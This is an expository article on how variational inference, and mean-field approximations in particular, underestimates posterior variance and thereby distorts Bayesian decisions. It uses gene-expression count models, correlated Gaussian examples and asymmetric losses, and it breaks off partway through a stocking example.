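# How underestimated posterior variance in variational inference distorts Bayesian decisions

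## Generative models, posteriors and decisions by expected loss

Bayesian statistics uses data to compute a probability distribution over unknown quantities, called the posterior, and Bayesian decision theory chooses the action with the smallest average loss under that distribution. For most models of practical interest, the posterior can't be computed exactly, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution found by numerical optimisation. *Variational Inference: A Review for Statisticians* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) notes that the method generally underestimates the posterior's variance, and that this may be acceptable for some tasks. It can matter a good deal for decisions, because an analyst who treats the simpler distribution as the posterior may underrate a risk and choose the wrong action.

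### A hidden level behind a noisy count

A generative model is a joint distribution $p(x,z)$ that describes how hidden quantities $z$ produce observed data $x$. Single-cell RNA sequencing supplies a compact case. The technique counts RNA molecules from each gene in a single cell, and the count reflects the gene's true activity only loosely. Sarkar and Stephens, in *Clarifying confusion in scRNA-seq analysis*, recommend keeping the true level apart from the measurement error, and starting with a Poisson distribution for the error. For the true level, *Accounting for technical noise in differential expression analysis* uses a log-normal distribution. Put the two together, with $z$ the logarithm of the gene's true expression level in convenient units:

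$$z \sim N(0,1), \qquad x \mid z \sim \text{Poisson}(e^z).$$

(Real models also scale the Poisson mean by the cell's library size, roughly the total number of molecules counted in it, as *Gene regulatory network in single cells based on the Poisson log-normal model* (2021) does.)

Suppose the count is 3. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior, the distribution of the unknown given the data under the model:

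$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(x,z)\,dz.$$

The denominator, known as the evidence, is the hard part to compute. For one gene, a grid of a few dozen points is enough. It gives $p(3)$ of about 0.081 and a posterior for $z$ with mean 0.69 and standard deviation 0.57, compared with 0 and 1 before observing the count. But the levels of different genes are correlated, so a realistic model includes many genes jointly, and the integral then runs over all their levels at once. With twenty grid points per gene, ten genes need about $10^{13}$ evaluations. Stoehr and Robin (2024), in *Composite likelihood inference for the Poisson log-normal model*, call the posterior of this model intractable and variational methods the standard approach to it. Discrete unknowns cause the same difficulty. Blei and colleagues show that sorting $n$ observations into $K$ clusters leads to a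 sum over $K^n$ assignments, which is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ terms for three clusters and a hundred observations.

The older remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which simulates draws whose distribution approaches the exact posterior as the simulation runs longer. Blei and colleagues would use MCMC for a small, expensive data set where precision is worth the wait, and variational inference for a very large one, such as a billion text documents.

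### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference starts from a family of tractable distributions $q(z)$ and looks for the member closest to the exact posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z) - \log p(z \mid x)],$$

an average taken under $q$. (The forward KL, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, takes its average under the exact posterior, and the two generally differ.) It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals the posterior. As written it is useless for computation, since it contains the very posterior that nobody can evaluate. Substitute $\log p(z \mid x) = \log p(x,z) - \log p(x)$. The term $\log p(x)$ does not involve $z$, so it comes out of the average, and rearranging gives

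$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Computing it requires only the joint distribution, which the modeller has already specified.

The left side does not depend on $q$, so with the model fixed, any increase in the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. For the count of 3, $\log p(x)$ is −2.517. Taking the prior $N(0,1)$ as $q$ gives an ELBO of −3.440 and a divergence of 0.924, while the best Gaussian gives −2.528 and 0.012, a change of 0.912 in each. The remaining divergence comes from the posterior's slight skew, which no Gaussian can match. *Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models* (2025) likewise finds that a Gaussian describes this kind of one-dimensional posterior well, except for small counts under a weak prior.

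In a realistic model, the analyst can compute the ELBO (−2.528 here) but not the log evidence (−2.517), so the ELBO alone does not show how far $q$ is from the posterior. If the optimiser also adjusts the model's own parameters, the log evidence changes too, and a higher ELBO no longer implies a closer $q$.

### Mean-field families and encoders

The commonest restriction on $q$ is the mean-field family, which treats the unknowns as independent of one another:

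$$q(z) = \prod_j q_j(z_j).$$

Each factor can take any shape, so the family can represent the distribution of any single unknown, but not correlations between unknowns. It is computationally attractive because the number of quantities to fit grows only linearly with the number of unknowns, as Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) point out in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*. For a thousand unknowns, a Gaussian $q$ with a full covariance matrix has 500,500 variances and covariances, while a mean-field Gaussian has 1,000 variances.

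Classical variational inference also fits a separate $q$ for every data point, which is slow when there are a million cells. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one neural network, the encoder, takes $x$ as input and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian $q(z \mid x)$. A second network, the decoder, maps $z$ to a distribution over $x$ and so forms part of the generative model. Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO summed over the data set. After that, computing $q$ for a new data point takes one pass through the encoder. Sharing one encoder across all data points is called amortised inference, and *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) still describes it in essentially these terms.

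An encoder shared across all data points may lack the capacity to output the best Gaussian for each $x$. According to the review *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), the divergence from the exact posterior is therefore expected to be larger than with separate fits. The standard encoder's Gaussian also has a diagonal covariance matrix, which makes it a mean-field approximation. Kingma and Welling chose that form for convenience, and an encoder can output a richer one.

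### Latent variables and model parameters

Each cell has its own $z$, but all cells share the decoder's weights. Shared parameters like these are usually written $\theta$. Data from more cells usually make the estimate of $\theta$ more precise, but they help much less with the level in one particular cell, because each new cell adds its own unknown.

Blei and colleagues count parameters among the unknowns, so their $q$ covers both parameters and latent variables. In Kingma and Welling's main algorithm, only the latent variables get a distribution, and $\theta$ gets a single best-fitting value. Such a VAE therefore has no variance for its parameters, and replacing $q(z \mid x)$ with the exact posterior at the fitted $\theta$ would not supply any. The difference matters when diagnosing bad decisions, for which *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues,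 2020) distinguishes two causes: the fitted model may differ from the process that generated the data, and $q$ may differ from the posterior under the fitted model. Using the exact posterior would remove only the second cause.

### The expected-loss rule

Let $L(z,a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. The Bayes action under the exact posterior is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \int L(z,a)\,p(z \mid x)\,dz.$$

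The justification is short. Take any policy $\delta$ that assigns an action to each possible data set. Its average loss under the model is

$$\int p(x)\left[\int L(z,\delta(x))\,p(z \mid x)\,dz\right]dx,$$

and since $p(x)$ is never negative, a policy that makes the bracket as small as possible for each $x$ separately also makes the whole as small as possible. The bracket is the posterior expected loss. Nothing about $L$ enters the calculation of $p(z \mid x)$, so a single posterior serves every loss function, including one that somebody thinks of next year.

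Put $q$ in the posterior's place and the argument fails, because the action now minimises a different average. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, observe that standard approximations try to represent the posterior as a whole and carry no guarantee of accuracy in the regions that are critical for a decision. (They say the same of a finite set of MCMC draws.) The natural measure of the damage is regret, the extra expected loss, measured under the exact posterior, of the action chosen from $q$:

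$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid x)}[L(z,a_q)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid x)}[L(z,a^*)],$$

where $a_q$ is the Bayes action under $q$. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, builds a theory on this quantity and calls an approximation adequate for a given decision when its regret stays within a stated tolerance. Adequacy is a property of $q$ and the loss together. If the decision is to report an estimate of $z$ under squared error, for instance, the regret is the squared distance between the two means, and a $q$ with the right mean has none, however wrong its variance.

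An approximation with a small divergence from the exact posterior can still lead to a poor decision. Suppose $q$ matches the exact posterior except that it omits the top 1 per cent of values of $z$, with the rest scaled up to compensate. The ratio $q/p$ is then $1/0.99$ wherever $q$ has any mass, so the reverse KL is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.010, slightly smaller than for the Gaussian fit to the count of 3. Suppose also that a follow-up test carries a loss of 1, while skipping it carries a loss of 1,000 if $z$ lies in the top 1 per cent and 0 otherwise. Skipping has an expected loss of 10 under the exact posterior but 0 under $q$, so an analyst using $q$ skips the test, with a regret of 9. When the loss cannot exceed some value $B$, Pinsker's inequality caps the regret at $2B\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, but here the cap is about 142, and in practice the analyst does not know the KL needed to calculate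 it.

### Plug-in estimates and predictions

Few expected losses have a formula even under $q$, so practitioners simulate. The plug-in estimate of a posterior expectation draws $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from $q$ and averages as if they had come from the exact posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid x)}[f(z)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i).$$

More draws reduce the simulation noise but not the error in $q$. In the follow-up example, the plug-in estimate of the loss from skipping is exactly zero at any $n$. Lopez and colleagues call the estimator "naive but practical" and list two alternatives: reweighting the draws towards the exact posterior, or dropping $q$ after training and running MCMC. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) fits $q$ by maximising the ELBO, uses it in place of the posterior in downstream decisions, and reweights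 its draws to correct for its bias.

*Deep Generative Modeling for Single-cell Transcriptomics* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) presented scVI, a VAE with a mean-field $q$ for single-cell gene expression counts. To judge whether a gene is more active in one cell than in another, scVI draws from $q$ for both cells, estimates the probability of each hypothesis, and takes the logarithm of their ratio. The paper treats a value beyond 3 in either direction, or odds of about 20 to 1, as strong evidence. The published analysis averages this score over many pairs of cells. For a single pair, calling the gene more active only when the score exceeds 3 minimizes expected loss for someone who considers a false call 20 times as bad as a missed one, but only if the odds come from the exact posterior.

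Many decisions concern a future observation instead of a hidden quantity. The posterior predictive density is the density of a new observation after averaging over the posterior:

$$p(x_{\text{new}} \mid x) = \int p(x_{\text{new}} \mid z)\,p(z \mid x)\,dz.$$

The same expected-loss rule applies when the loss depends on a new observation $x_{\text{new}}$, because averaging that loss over $p(x_{\text{new}} \mid z)$ gives a loss on $z$. For a second count drawn around the same hidden level as the count of 3, the predictive mean is 2.31 and the predictive variance is 3.95. Poisson noise contributes 2.31 of that variance and would remain even if $z$ were known exactly. The other 1.64 comes from uncertainty about $z$, and only this part shrinks when a narrower $q$ with the same predictive mean replaces the posterior.

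### Two correlated unknowns

A single unknown hides the effect of the mean-field restriction, since there is nothing for it to be independent of. The smallest case that shows it has two latent variables and a Gaussian exact posterior:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} \Bigm|\, x \;\sim\; N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

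In the posterior over $z_1$ and $z_2$, both means are 0, both variances are 1, and the correlation is 0.9. A simple model produces this posterior. Under the prior, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.9. The only data point is a noisy measurement of their difference, which has noise variance 0.211 and equals zero. This measurement makes $z_1$ and $z_2$ correlated but gives no information about their average.

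Margossian and colleagues analyse the general version of this problem, a correlated Gaussian posterior with a mean-field Gaussian as $q$. The posterior, the fitted $q$ and the regret of many decisions all have exact formulas, so any discrepancy comes from the approximation, not from simulation noise or a poor optimiser. The mean-field fit gets both means right but gives each unknown a variance below 1. How much this matters depends on which combination of the unknowns affects the decision. Under the exact posterior, the sum $z_1+z_2$ has variance 3.8 and the difference $z_1-z_2$ has variance 0.2.

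## Why maximising the ELBO tends to give too little variance

With the model fixed, maximising the ELBO minimises the reverse KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior. The usual explanation of the missing variance starts from that fact and has three premises:

1. The variational family does not contain the exact posterior, so every available $q$ is wrong somewhere.
2. The reverse KL averages the mismatch under $q$, not under the posterior.
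3. An average of this kind is large when $q$ has mass where the posterior has almost none, but rises only a little when $q$ misses mass that the posterior has.

A narrow $q$ usually achieves a higher ELBO than a wide one, but the premises don't guarantee this, and we can't tell from them how much $q$ underestimates the variance.

### Misplaced mass and missing mass

Because the reverse KL averages $\log q(z) - \log p(z \mid x)$ under $q$, a region where $q$ is close to zero contributes almost nothing, however much mass the posterior has there. Leaving out a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the posterior, and keeping the rest in proportion, costs $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. That was about 0.010 for the missing 1 per cent in the follow-up-test example, and it is still only 0.69 for half of the posterior. Misplaced mass can cost far more. Moving 1 per cent of $q$ into a region with posterior probability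 $10^{-10}$ costs 0.17, and if the region has probability $10^{-100}$ the cost is 2.25. (The forward KL behaves in the opposite way, and is infinite as soon as $q$ leaves out any region to which the posterior gives positive probability.)

The asymmetry does not reduce the variance on its own. Suppose the posterior is a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, and $q$ is a Gaussian with the same mean but variance $v$. The reverse KL is then $\tfrac12(v - 1 - \log v)$. Halving the variance gives a KL of 0.097 and doubling it gives 0.153, so the narrow error is penalised less. But the KL is zero at $v=1$, and a competent optimiser will find that value. The asymmetry matters only when the variational family excludes the exact posterior, and a mild mismatch has only a mild effect. For the count of 3 in the one-gene example, where the only mismatch is a slight skew, the best Gaussian has variance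 0.30, against 0.32 for the exact posterior.

### The best independent Gaussian

Correlation is a much more serious mismatch for a mean-field $q$, and when the posterior is Gaussian the damage has an exact formula. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, derive it in a few lines. Let the posterior over $n$ unknowns be $N(\mu,\Sigma)$, and let $q$ be $N(\nu,\Psi)$ with $\Psi$ diagonal. Then

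$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12\left[(\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \text{tr}(\Psi\Sigma^{-1}) - \log|\Psi| + \log|\Sigma| - n\right].$$

Only the first term involves $\nu$. It is never negative, and $\nu=\mu$ makes it zero, so $q$ gets the mean right. Because $\Psi$ is diagonal, the terms that contain it split into a separate piece for each unknown:

$$\tfrac12\left[(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}\Psi_{ii} - \log\Psi_{ii}\right].$$

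Setting the derivative with respect to $\Psi_{ii}$ to zero gives

$$\Psi_{ii} = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the precision matrix. The best $q$ thus matches the diagonal of the precision matrix, which is not the same as matching the diagonal of the covariance matrix unless the unknowns are uncorrelated. In the running example the determinant of $\Sigma$ is $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$, and

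$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

so each unknown has variance 0.19 under $q$ instead of 1. Its standard deviation is 0.44, less than half of what it should be.

The figure of 0.19 is also the variance that $z_1$ would have under the exact posterior if somebody revealed the value of $z_2$. Margossian and colleagues use this fact to show that the fitted variance can never exceed the true one. The law of total variance splits the variance of $z_1$ into two parts:

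$$\text{Var}(z_1) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(z_1 \mid z_2)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[z_1 \mid z_2]) = 0.19 + 0.81.$$

Given $z_2$, the mean of $z_1$ is $0.9z_2$, and as $z_2$ varies this mean has variance 0.81. The mean-field fit keeps the variance $z_1$ would have if $z_2$ were known, but omits the 0.81 that comes from uncertainty about $z_2$. For any number of correlated Gaussian unknowns, the variance of each one splits in the same way, with all the others in place of $z_2$. Neither part can be negative, so the fitted variance cannot exceed the true one.

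Why does the inherited part vanish, when $q$ does assign some uncertainty to $z_2$? Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, recall the condition that the best factorised $q$ satisfies. For two unknowns it reads

$$q_1(z_1) \propto \exp\left(\int \log p(z_1,z_2 \mid x)\,q_2(z_2)\,dz_2\right).$$

The true distribution of $z_1$ is the average of the conditional densities $p(z_1 \mid z_2, x)$ over the posterior of $z_2$. These densities are Gaussians with variance 0.19 and different means, and their mixture has variance 1. The condition above averages their logarithms instead. Averaging the logarithms of Gaussians with equal variance produces another Gaussian with that same variance, centred at the average of their means, so the spread of the means does not add to the variance. This is true for any $q_2$, so an independent $q$ ends up with variances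 of 0.19 even if its factors are not restricted to Gaussians.

An independent $q$ could match the posterior variance of each unknown by setting both variances to 1, but its reverse KL would then be 3.43, against 0.83 at the optimum. Independent draws with variance 1 often land near points such as $(1,-1)$, where the posterior density is about 1/22,000 of its peak. Reverse KL heavily penalises a $q$ that puts probability there, which is the asymmetry in the usual explanation. The asymmetry matters here because an independent $q$ cannot match the posterior exactly.

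The deficit grows with the number of correlated unknowns, though it soon levels off. If every pair has correlation $\varepsilon$, Margossian and Saul show that the ratio of fitted to true variance is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1+(n-1)\varepsilon)}{1+(n-2)\varepsilon},$$

which tends to $1-\varepsilon$ as $n$ increases. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.19 for two unknowns, 0.11 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. At 0.5 it starts at 0.75 and tends to 0.5, so even moderate correlations can halve every variance.

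Over the same range, the reverse KL per unknown falls from 0.42 with two unknowns to 0.03 with a hundred, and Margossian and Saul prove that it approaches zero as the number of unknowns grows. An analyst who knew the divergence and judged the fit by its value per unknown would conclude that the approximation was improving, even though its variance for each unknown was becoming less accurate.

### What an independent $q$ can get right

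Margossian and colleagues prove that no choice of objective can fully correct these errors while $q$ remains factorised. They consider three measures of uncertainty, namely the marginal variances $\Sigma_{ii}$, the marginal precisions $(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}$, and the generalised variance $|\Sigma|$, which is the determinant of the covariance matrix and summarises the volume the distribution occupies. If the posterior's covariance matrix is not diagonal, a factorised $q$ can match at most one of the three. The theorem holds however $q$ was chosen, and neither distribution has to be Gaussian.

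Its core is an inequality of Hadamard's, by which the determinant of a covariance matrix is less than the product of its diagonal entries whenever the matrix is not diagonal. Applying the inequality to $\Sigma$ and then to $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives

$$\prod_i \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}} \;<\; |\Sigma| \;<\; \prod_i \Sigma_{ii}.$$

For a factorised $q$, the generalised variance is just the product of its variances. If $q$ matches the precisions, its generalised variance equals the left-hand side and is too small. If it matches the variances, its generalised variance equals the right-hand side and is too large. In the running example the three quantities are 0.036, 0.19 and 1, and the possible fits look like this:

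| | Variance of each unknown | Precision of each unknown | Generalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| $q$ matching precisions | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 |
| $q$ matching generalised variance | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |
| $q$ matching variances | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minimising the reverse KL matches precisions, while minimising the forward KL matches variances. Other divergences lead to other compromises.

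Whether a fit is overconfident, underconfident or correct therefore depends on the quantity in question. The reverse-KL fit has too little variance for $z_1$ and $z_2$ individually, and too little generalised variance for the pair. It has exactly the right variance for $z_1$ when $z_2$ is known, and too much for some combinations of the two unknowns. The forward-KL fit has the right variance for each unknown separately but too much generalised variance for the pair.

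Wang and Blei (2017) say in the introduction to *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* that a mean-field Gaussian recovers the marginal variance in large samples, but their lemma shows that it recovers the precision. In the running example, the marginal variance is 1, while matching the precision gives a variance of 0.19. Wang and Blei's proof that $q$ is "underdispersed" concerns entropy, which for a Gaussian depends only on the generalised variance.

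### Posteriors with separated modes

The variance can also be too small when the posterior has more than one mode. Suppose the posterior of a single unknown is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5, so that its overall variance is 26. If $q$ must be a single Gaussian, it can cover one mode or both. Maximising the ELBO minimises the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which is 0.69 if $q$ covers only one mode. It is about 3.7 if $q$ has the correct mean and variance, because much of its mass then lies between the modes, where the posterior has little. The best $q$ therefore has variance 1 instead of 26. If the modes are at −50 and 50, the true variance is 2,501, but the best $q$ still has variance 1 and a divergence of 0.69. This is what Margossian and Saul mean when they say that a collapse onto one mode can understate the variance by an arbitrarily large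 amount.

With a single unknown, the independence assumption has no effect, so the low variance in this case comes from the Gaussian shape. A factor of free shape could represent both modes. With two unknowns and modes at $(5,5)$ and $(-5,-5)$, free shapes no longer help. If each factor has both modes, independence puts half of the mass of $q$ around $(5,-5)$ and $(-5,5)$, where the posterior has practically none, and the reverse KL is about 21, whereas it is still 0.69 if $q$ covers only one mode.

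By symmetry, the two modes are equally good choices, and which one the optimiser finds depends on where it starts. Sheng and colleagues point out that the mean-field problem generally has more than one solution. The solution is unique when the posterior is strongly log-concave, meaning roughly that its log density curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. A posterior with two separated modes violates that condition. When the modes are unequal, the optimiser can settle on a worse solution. A $q$ on a mode with posterior probability $w$ has a KL divergence from the posterior of about $-\log w$, or 4.6 for a mode that holds 1 per cent of the posterior. That is far from the best value, but small moves away from the mode increase the divergence, so an optimiser that starts nearby can stay there.

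When modes overlap, the direction of the error is less certain. Margossian and Saul cite a result of Turner and Sahani for a mixture of largely overlapping one-dimensional Gaussians, in which the fitted Gaussian has more entropy than the exact posterior. They also compared mean-field Gaussian fits with long MCMC runs on five Bayesian posteriors, and with the calculated covariance of a mixture of well-separated Gaussians. In the "eight schools" hierarchical model, some unknowns had at least as much variance under $q$ as under the posterior. But averaged over the unknowns, the ratio of true to fitted variance was above 1 for all six targets. For non-Gaussian posteriors, then, the fitted variance is usually too small, but no theorem guarantees this for every unknown in every model.

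### A discrete class label

$q$ can also understate uncertainty about a category, although variance describes that kind of uncertainty poorly. Lopez and colleagues study a VAE for partly labelled images, in which the latent variables include the image's class $c$ and continuous variables. They assume that $q$ is exact for the continuous variables and that the exact posterior gives every class nonzero probability. As $q$'s probability for one class approaches 1, the reverse KL stays bounded, but the forward KL and the chi-square divergence (the average of $(p/q)^2$ under $q$, minus 1) grow without limit.

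The proof comes down to the terms for the class label. For a single image these are

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q(c)\log q(c) - \sum_c q(c)\log p(c), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

In the reverse KL, the first sum is minus an entropy, which lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of classes. The second sum is finite because no $p(c)$ is zero. In the forward KL, if $p(c)$ is positive, the term for class $c$ goes to infinity as $q(c)$ goes to zero.

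The reverse KL barely distinguishes a classifier that is almost certain from one that gives the other classes a thousand times less probability. Suppose the exact posterior over nine classes gives 0.6 to one class and 0.05 to each of the others, while $q$ gives the leading class $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ equally among the rest. When $\varepsilon$ falls from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$, the reverse KL rises only from 0.503 to 0.511, close to its limit of $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.511$. The forward KL rises from 2.1 to 4.9, and the chi-square divergence from about 160 to 160,000.

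If $q(c)$ can take any values, however, the reverse KL is smallest when $q(c)=p(c)$, and the classifier is not overconfident. The proposition shows only that the reverse KL stays bounded when the classifier is nearly certain, so something else must cause the overconfidence. Lopez and colleagues suggest that one source is the separate classification loss added when training on labelled images, because neural networks trained to classify are often badly calibrated. The reverse KL then does little to correct this. They also remark that the reverse KL "can cover only one mode" and so tends to give many classes zero probability, but their proof does not establish this for a label with unrestricted probabilities.

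### More data

For model parameters, a larger data set shrinks the error in the variance, but generally not in proportion to the true variance. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under regularity conditions, the exact posterior of a fixed set of parameters approaches a Gaussian as the number of observations $N$ grows. Its covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information (the expected curvature of the log likelihood for one observation), divided by $N$. Wang and Blei prove a variational counterpart, in which the mean-field $q$ also concentrates on the true parameter value and its mean is a consistent estimate. After rescaling by $\sqrt N$, $q$ approaches the best factorised approximation to the limiting Gaussian, which is the precision-matching Gaussian derived above.

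Both variances therefore shrink like $1/N$, and their ratio approaches a constant. *Variational bagging* (2025) illustrates this with the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian whose covariance is known. Suppose the two coordinates of each observation have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the prior is flat. The posterior covariance matrix of the two means is then the running example's matrix divided by $N$. With 100 observations, the exact standard deviation of each mean is 0.1, and $q$ gives 0.044. With 10,000 observations, the figures are 0.01 and 0.0044. An interval that contains 95 per cent of $q$ contains about 61 per cent of the exact posterior, whatever the number of observations.

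Whether the underestimated variance matters depends on the scale of the decision. If a choice changes only when a mean moves by 0.5, it is safe under both the exact posterior and the variational approximation by the time there are 10,000 observations. But if the threshold stays within a few standard errors of the estimate as data accumulate, as it does in a significance test, more data doesn't help.

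Wang and Blei tested the theory on simulated data from a Poisson regression with random effects for groups of ten observations, using between 50 and 20,000 observations. They compared $q$ with the posterior estimated by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC. As the number of observations grew, the fitted distributions moved towards the true values. The slopes were close to them by 1,000 observations, but the intercept was close only at 20,000. The fitted distributions were also narrower than the MCMC ones. Wang and Blei found the same pattern in a simulated topic model.

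*Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace* (2025) credits Wang and Titterington with noticing in 2005, before this general proof, that the variational covariance is often too narrow compared with the inverse Fisher information. More recent work has extended the finding to finite samples and larger models. *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension* (2025) lets the number of parameters grow with the data and again finds that the mean-field Gaussian tends to be underdispersed. Sheng and colleagues bound the distance between $q$ and a mean-field version of the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted to the curvature of the log posterior at its peak.

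The theorem also holds when the model is wrong. According to *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (2019), both $q$ and the exact posterior then concentrate on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the true data distribution, and $q$ matches precisions as before. But intervals from the exact posterior may cover that value more or less often than their nominal rate. If they are too wide, a narrower $q$ could by chance come closer to the nominal rate, so having less variance than the exact posterior does not necessarily mean having too little.

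These limits all concern parameters that many observations share, not latent variables that belong to one data point. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the running example describe a single cell, their exact variances stay near 1 and their fitted variances near 0.19, however large the data set grows.

### Where the deficit shrinks or disappears

Giving $q$ a full covariance matrix removes the deficit in the running example, because the family then contains the exact posterior. Wang and Blei prove a large-sample version, in which a full-covariance Gaussian recovers the limiting covariance. In models with latent variables, however, that limit comes from a likelihood in which $q$ has already replaced the posterior of the latent variables. If the latent variables still have a mean-field $q$, the replacement can introduce an error that no covariance matrix for the parameters will fix. Wang and Blei give conditions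 under which the replacement makes no difference in the limit. A full covariance matrix also doesn't help when the posterior has separated modes, because a Gaussian $q$ has only one mode.

A mean-field Gaussian is also exact when the posterior is Gaussian and its unknowns are uncorrelated, which depends on the choice of coordinates. In the running example, $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ are independent, so a modeller who wrote the model in terms of the sum and the difference would lose nothing by using a mean-field $q$. In Margossian and Saul's eight-schools experiments, the shortfall in variance differed widely between versions of the model. They measured the logarithm of the ratio of true to fitted generalised variance, per unknown, which is 0.83 in the running example. It was 0.011 for a version in "non-centred" coordinates and 0.339 for a version with a small, fixed population variance, chosen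 to make the posterior highly correlated. Uncorrelated unknowns are not necessarily independent, so a mean-field $q$ can still fit a curved or multimodal posterior poorly when there is no correlation, and the formulas above would not detect this.

Posterior collapse is a VAE failure that can leave $q$ with a large variance. The encoder returns the prior for every data point, and the decoder produces the same distribution over $x$ whatever $z$ is. In the gene-expression example, $q$ would be $N(0,1)$ for every cell, with a standard deviation of 1 even after a count of 3, where a model that uses $z$ gives 0.57. Because the data then carry no information about $z$, the exact posterior under the fitted model is also the prior. The reverse KL is therefore zero and $q$ doesn't underestimate the variance, although the latent variable has become useless. Lopez and colleagues note that researchers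 disagree about the cause, and that some blame the inference procedure while others blame a deficient model.

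## Which decisions change when the variance is too small

In the running example, the exact posterior for $z_1$ is $N(0,1)$ and the mean-field $q$ is $N(0,0.19)$, with a standard deviation of 0.436. The two differ only in variance, so any regret in a decision about $z_1$ alone comes from that difference. How much regret there is depends on the loss.

An analyst who estimates $z_1$ under squared error has no regret, because $q$ has the right mean. The same is true under absolute error. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues give the median as the Bayes action for that loss, and the medians of $q$ and the true posterior are both 0.

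The analyst would still misjudge how good the estimate is. Reporting 0 has an expected squared error of 1, but the analyst calculates 0.19 under $q$. Suppose the analyst can buy an exact measurement of $z_1$ for 0.5. The measurement is worth buying because it removes an expected loss of 1, but under $q$ it appears to remove only 0.19. The analyst therefore declines it, with a regret of 0.5.

### Nonlinear quantities and lopsided losses

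The variance also affects the best estimate under squared error when the quantity of interest is a curved function of $z_1$. If $z_1$ is the logarithm of a gene's expression level, the level is $e^{z_1}$. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$, the mean of $e^{z_1}$ is $e^{v/2}$, so the best estimate is $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ under the exact posterior and $e^{0.095} = 1.10$ under $q$. The analyst who uses $q$ underestimates the level by a third, with a regret of $(1.649-1.100)^2 = 0.30$.

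That regret is small compared with the unavoidable loss, which is the exact posterior variance of $e^{z_1}$, or $e^2 - e = 4.67$. The error in the predicted loss is much larger than the regret. The analyst's estimate has an expected loss of 4.97 under the exact posterior but 0.25 under $q$.

A VAE's decoder is usually nonlinear, so estimates of its output have the same problem. If $z$ has mean 0 and variance $v$, the mean of a smooth function $f(z)$ is roughly $f(0) + \tfrac12 f''(0)\,v$, so the error in the estimate is about $\tfrac12 f''(0)$ times the missing variance. The error is zero for a linear decoder and small when the true and approximate variances are both small. For example, with variances of 0.01 and 0.0019, the two estimates of $e^{z_1}$ differ by only 0.004.

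A lopsided loss makes the variance matter even for $z_1$ itself. One of the losses that Kuśmierczyk and colleagues list is LinEx,

$$L(z,a) = e^{c(a-z)} - c(a-z) - 1,$$

which for positive $c$ penalises large overestimates exponentially and large underestimates only linearly. A sensible analyst therefore aims low. For a Gaussian with mean 0 the Bayes action is $-cv/2$, so the safety margin is proportional to the variance. With $c=2$ the margin should be 1, but $q$ gives 0.19. The expected loss rises from 2 to 4.43, against 0.38 under $q$. The regret is $e^{0.405c^2} - 1 - 0.405c^2$, which is 0.09 for $c=1$, 2.4 for $c=2$ and 34 for $c=3$.

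### Stocking for uncertain demand

Suppose a shop expects to sell $1{,}000 + 100z_1$ units next week. Each unit of unmet demand costs 95 cents and each unsold unit costs 5 cents. If the shop stocks $1{,}000 + 100a$ units, its loss in hundreds of dollars is

$$L(z_1,a) = \begin{cases} 0.95\,(z_1-a) & \text{if } z_1 > a,\\ 0.05\,(a-z_1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

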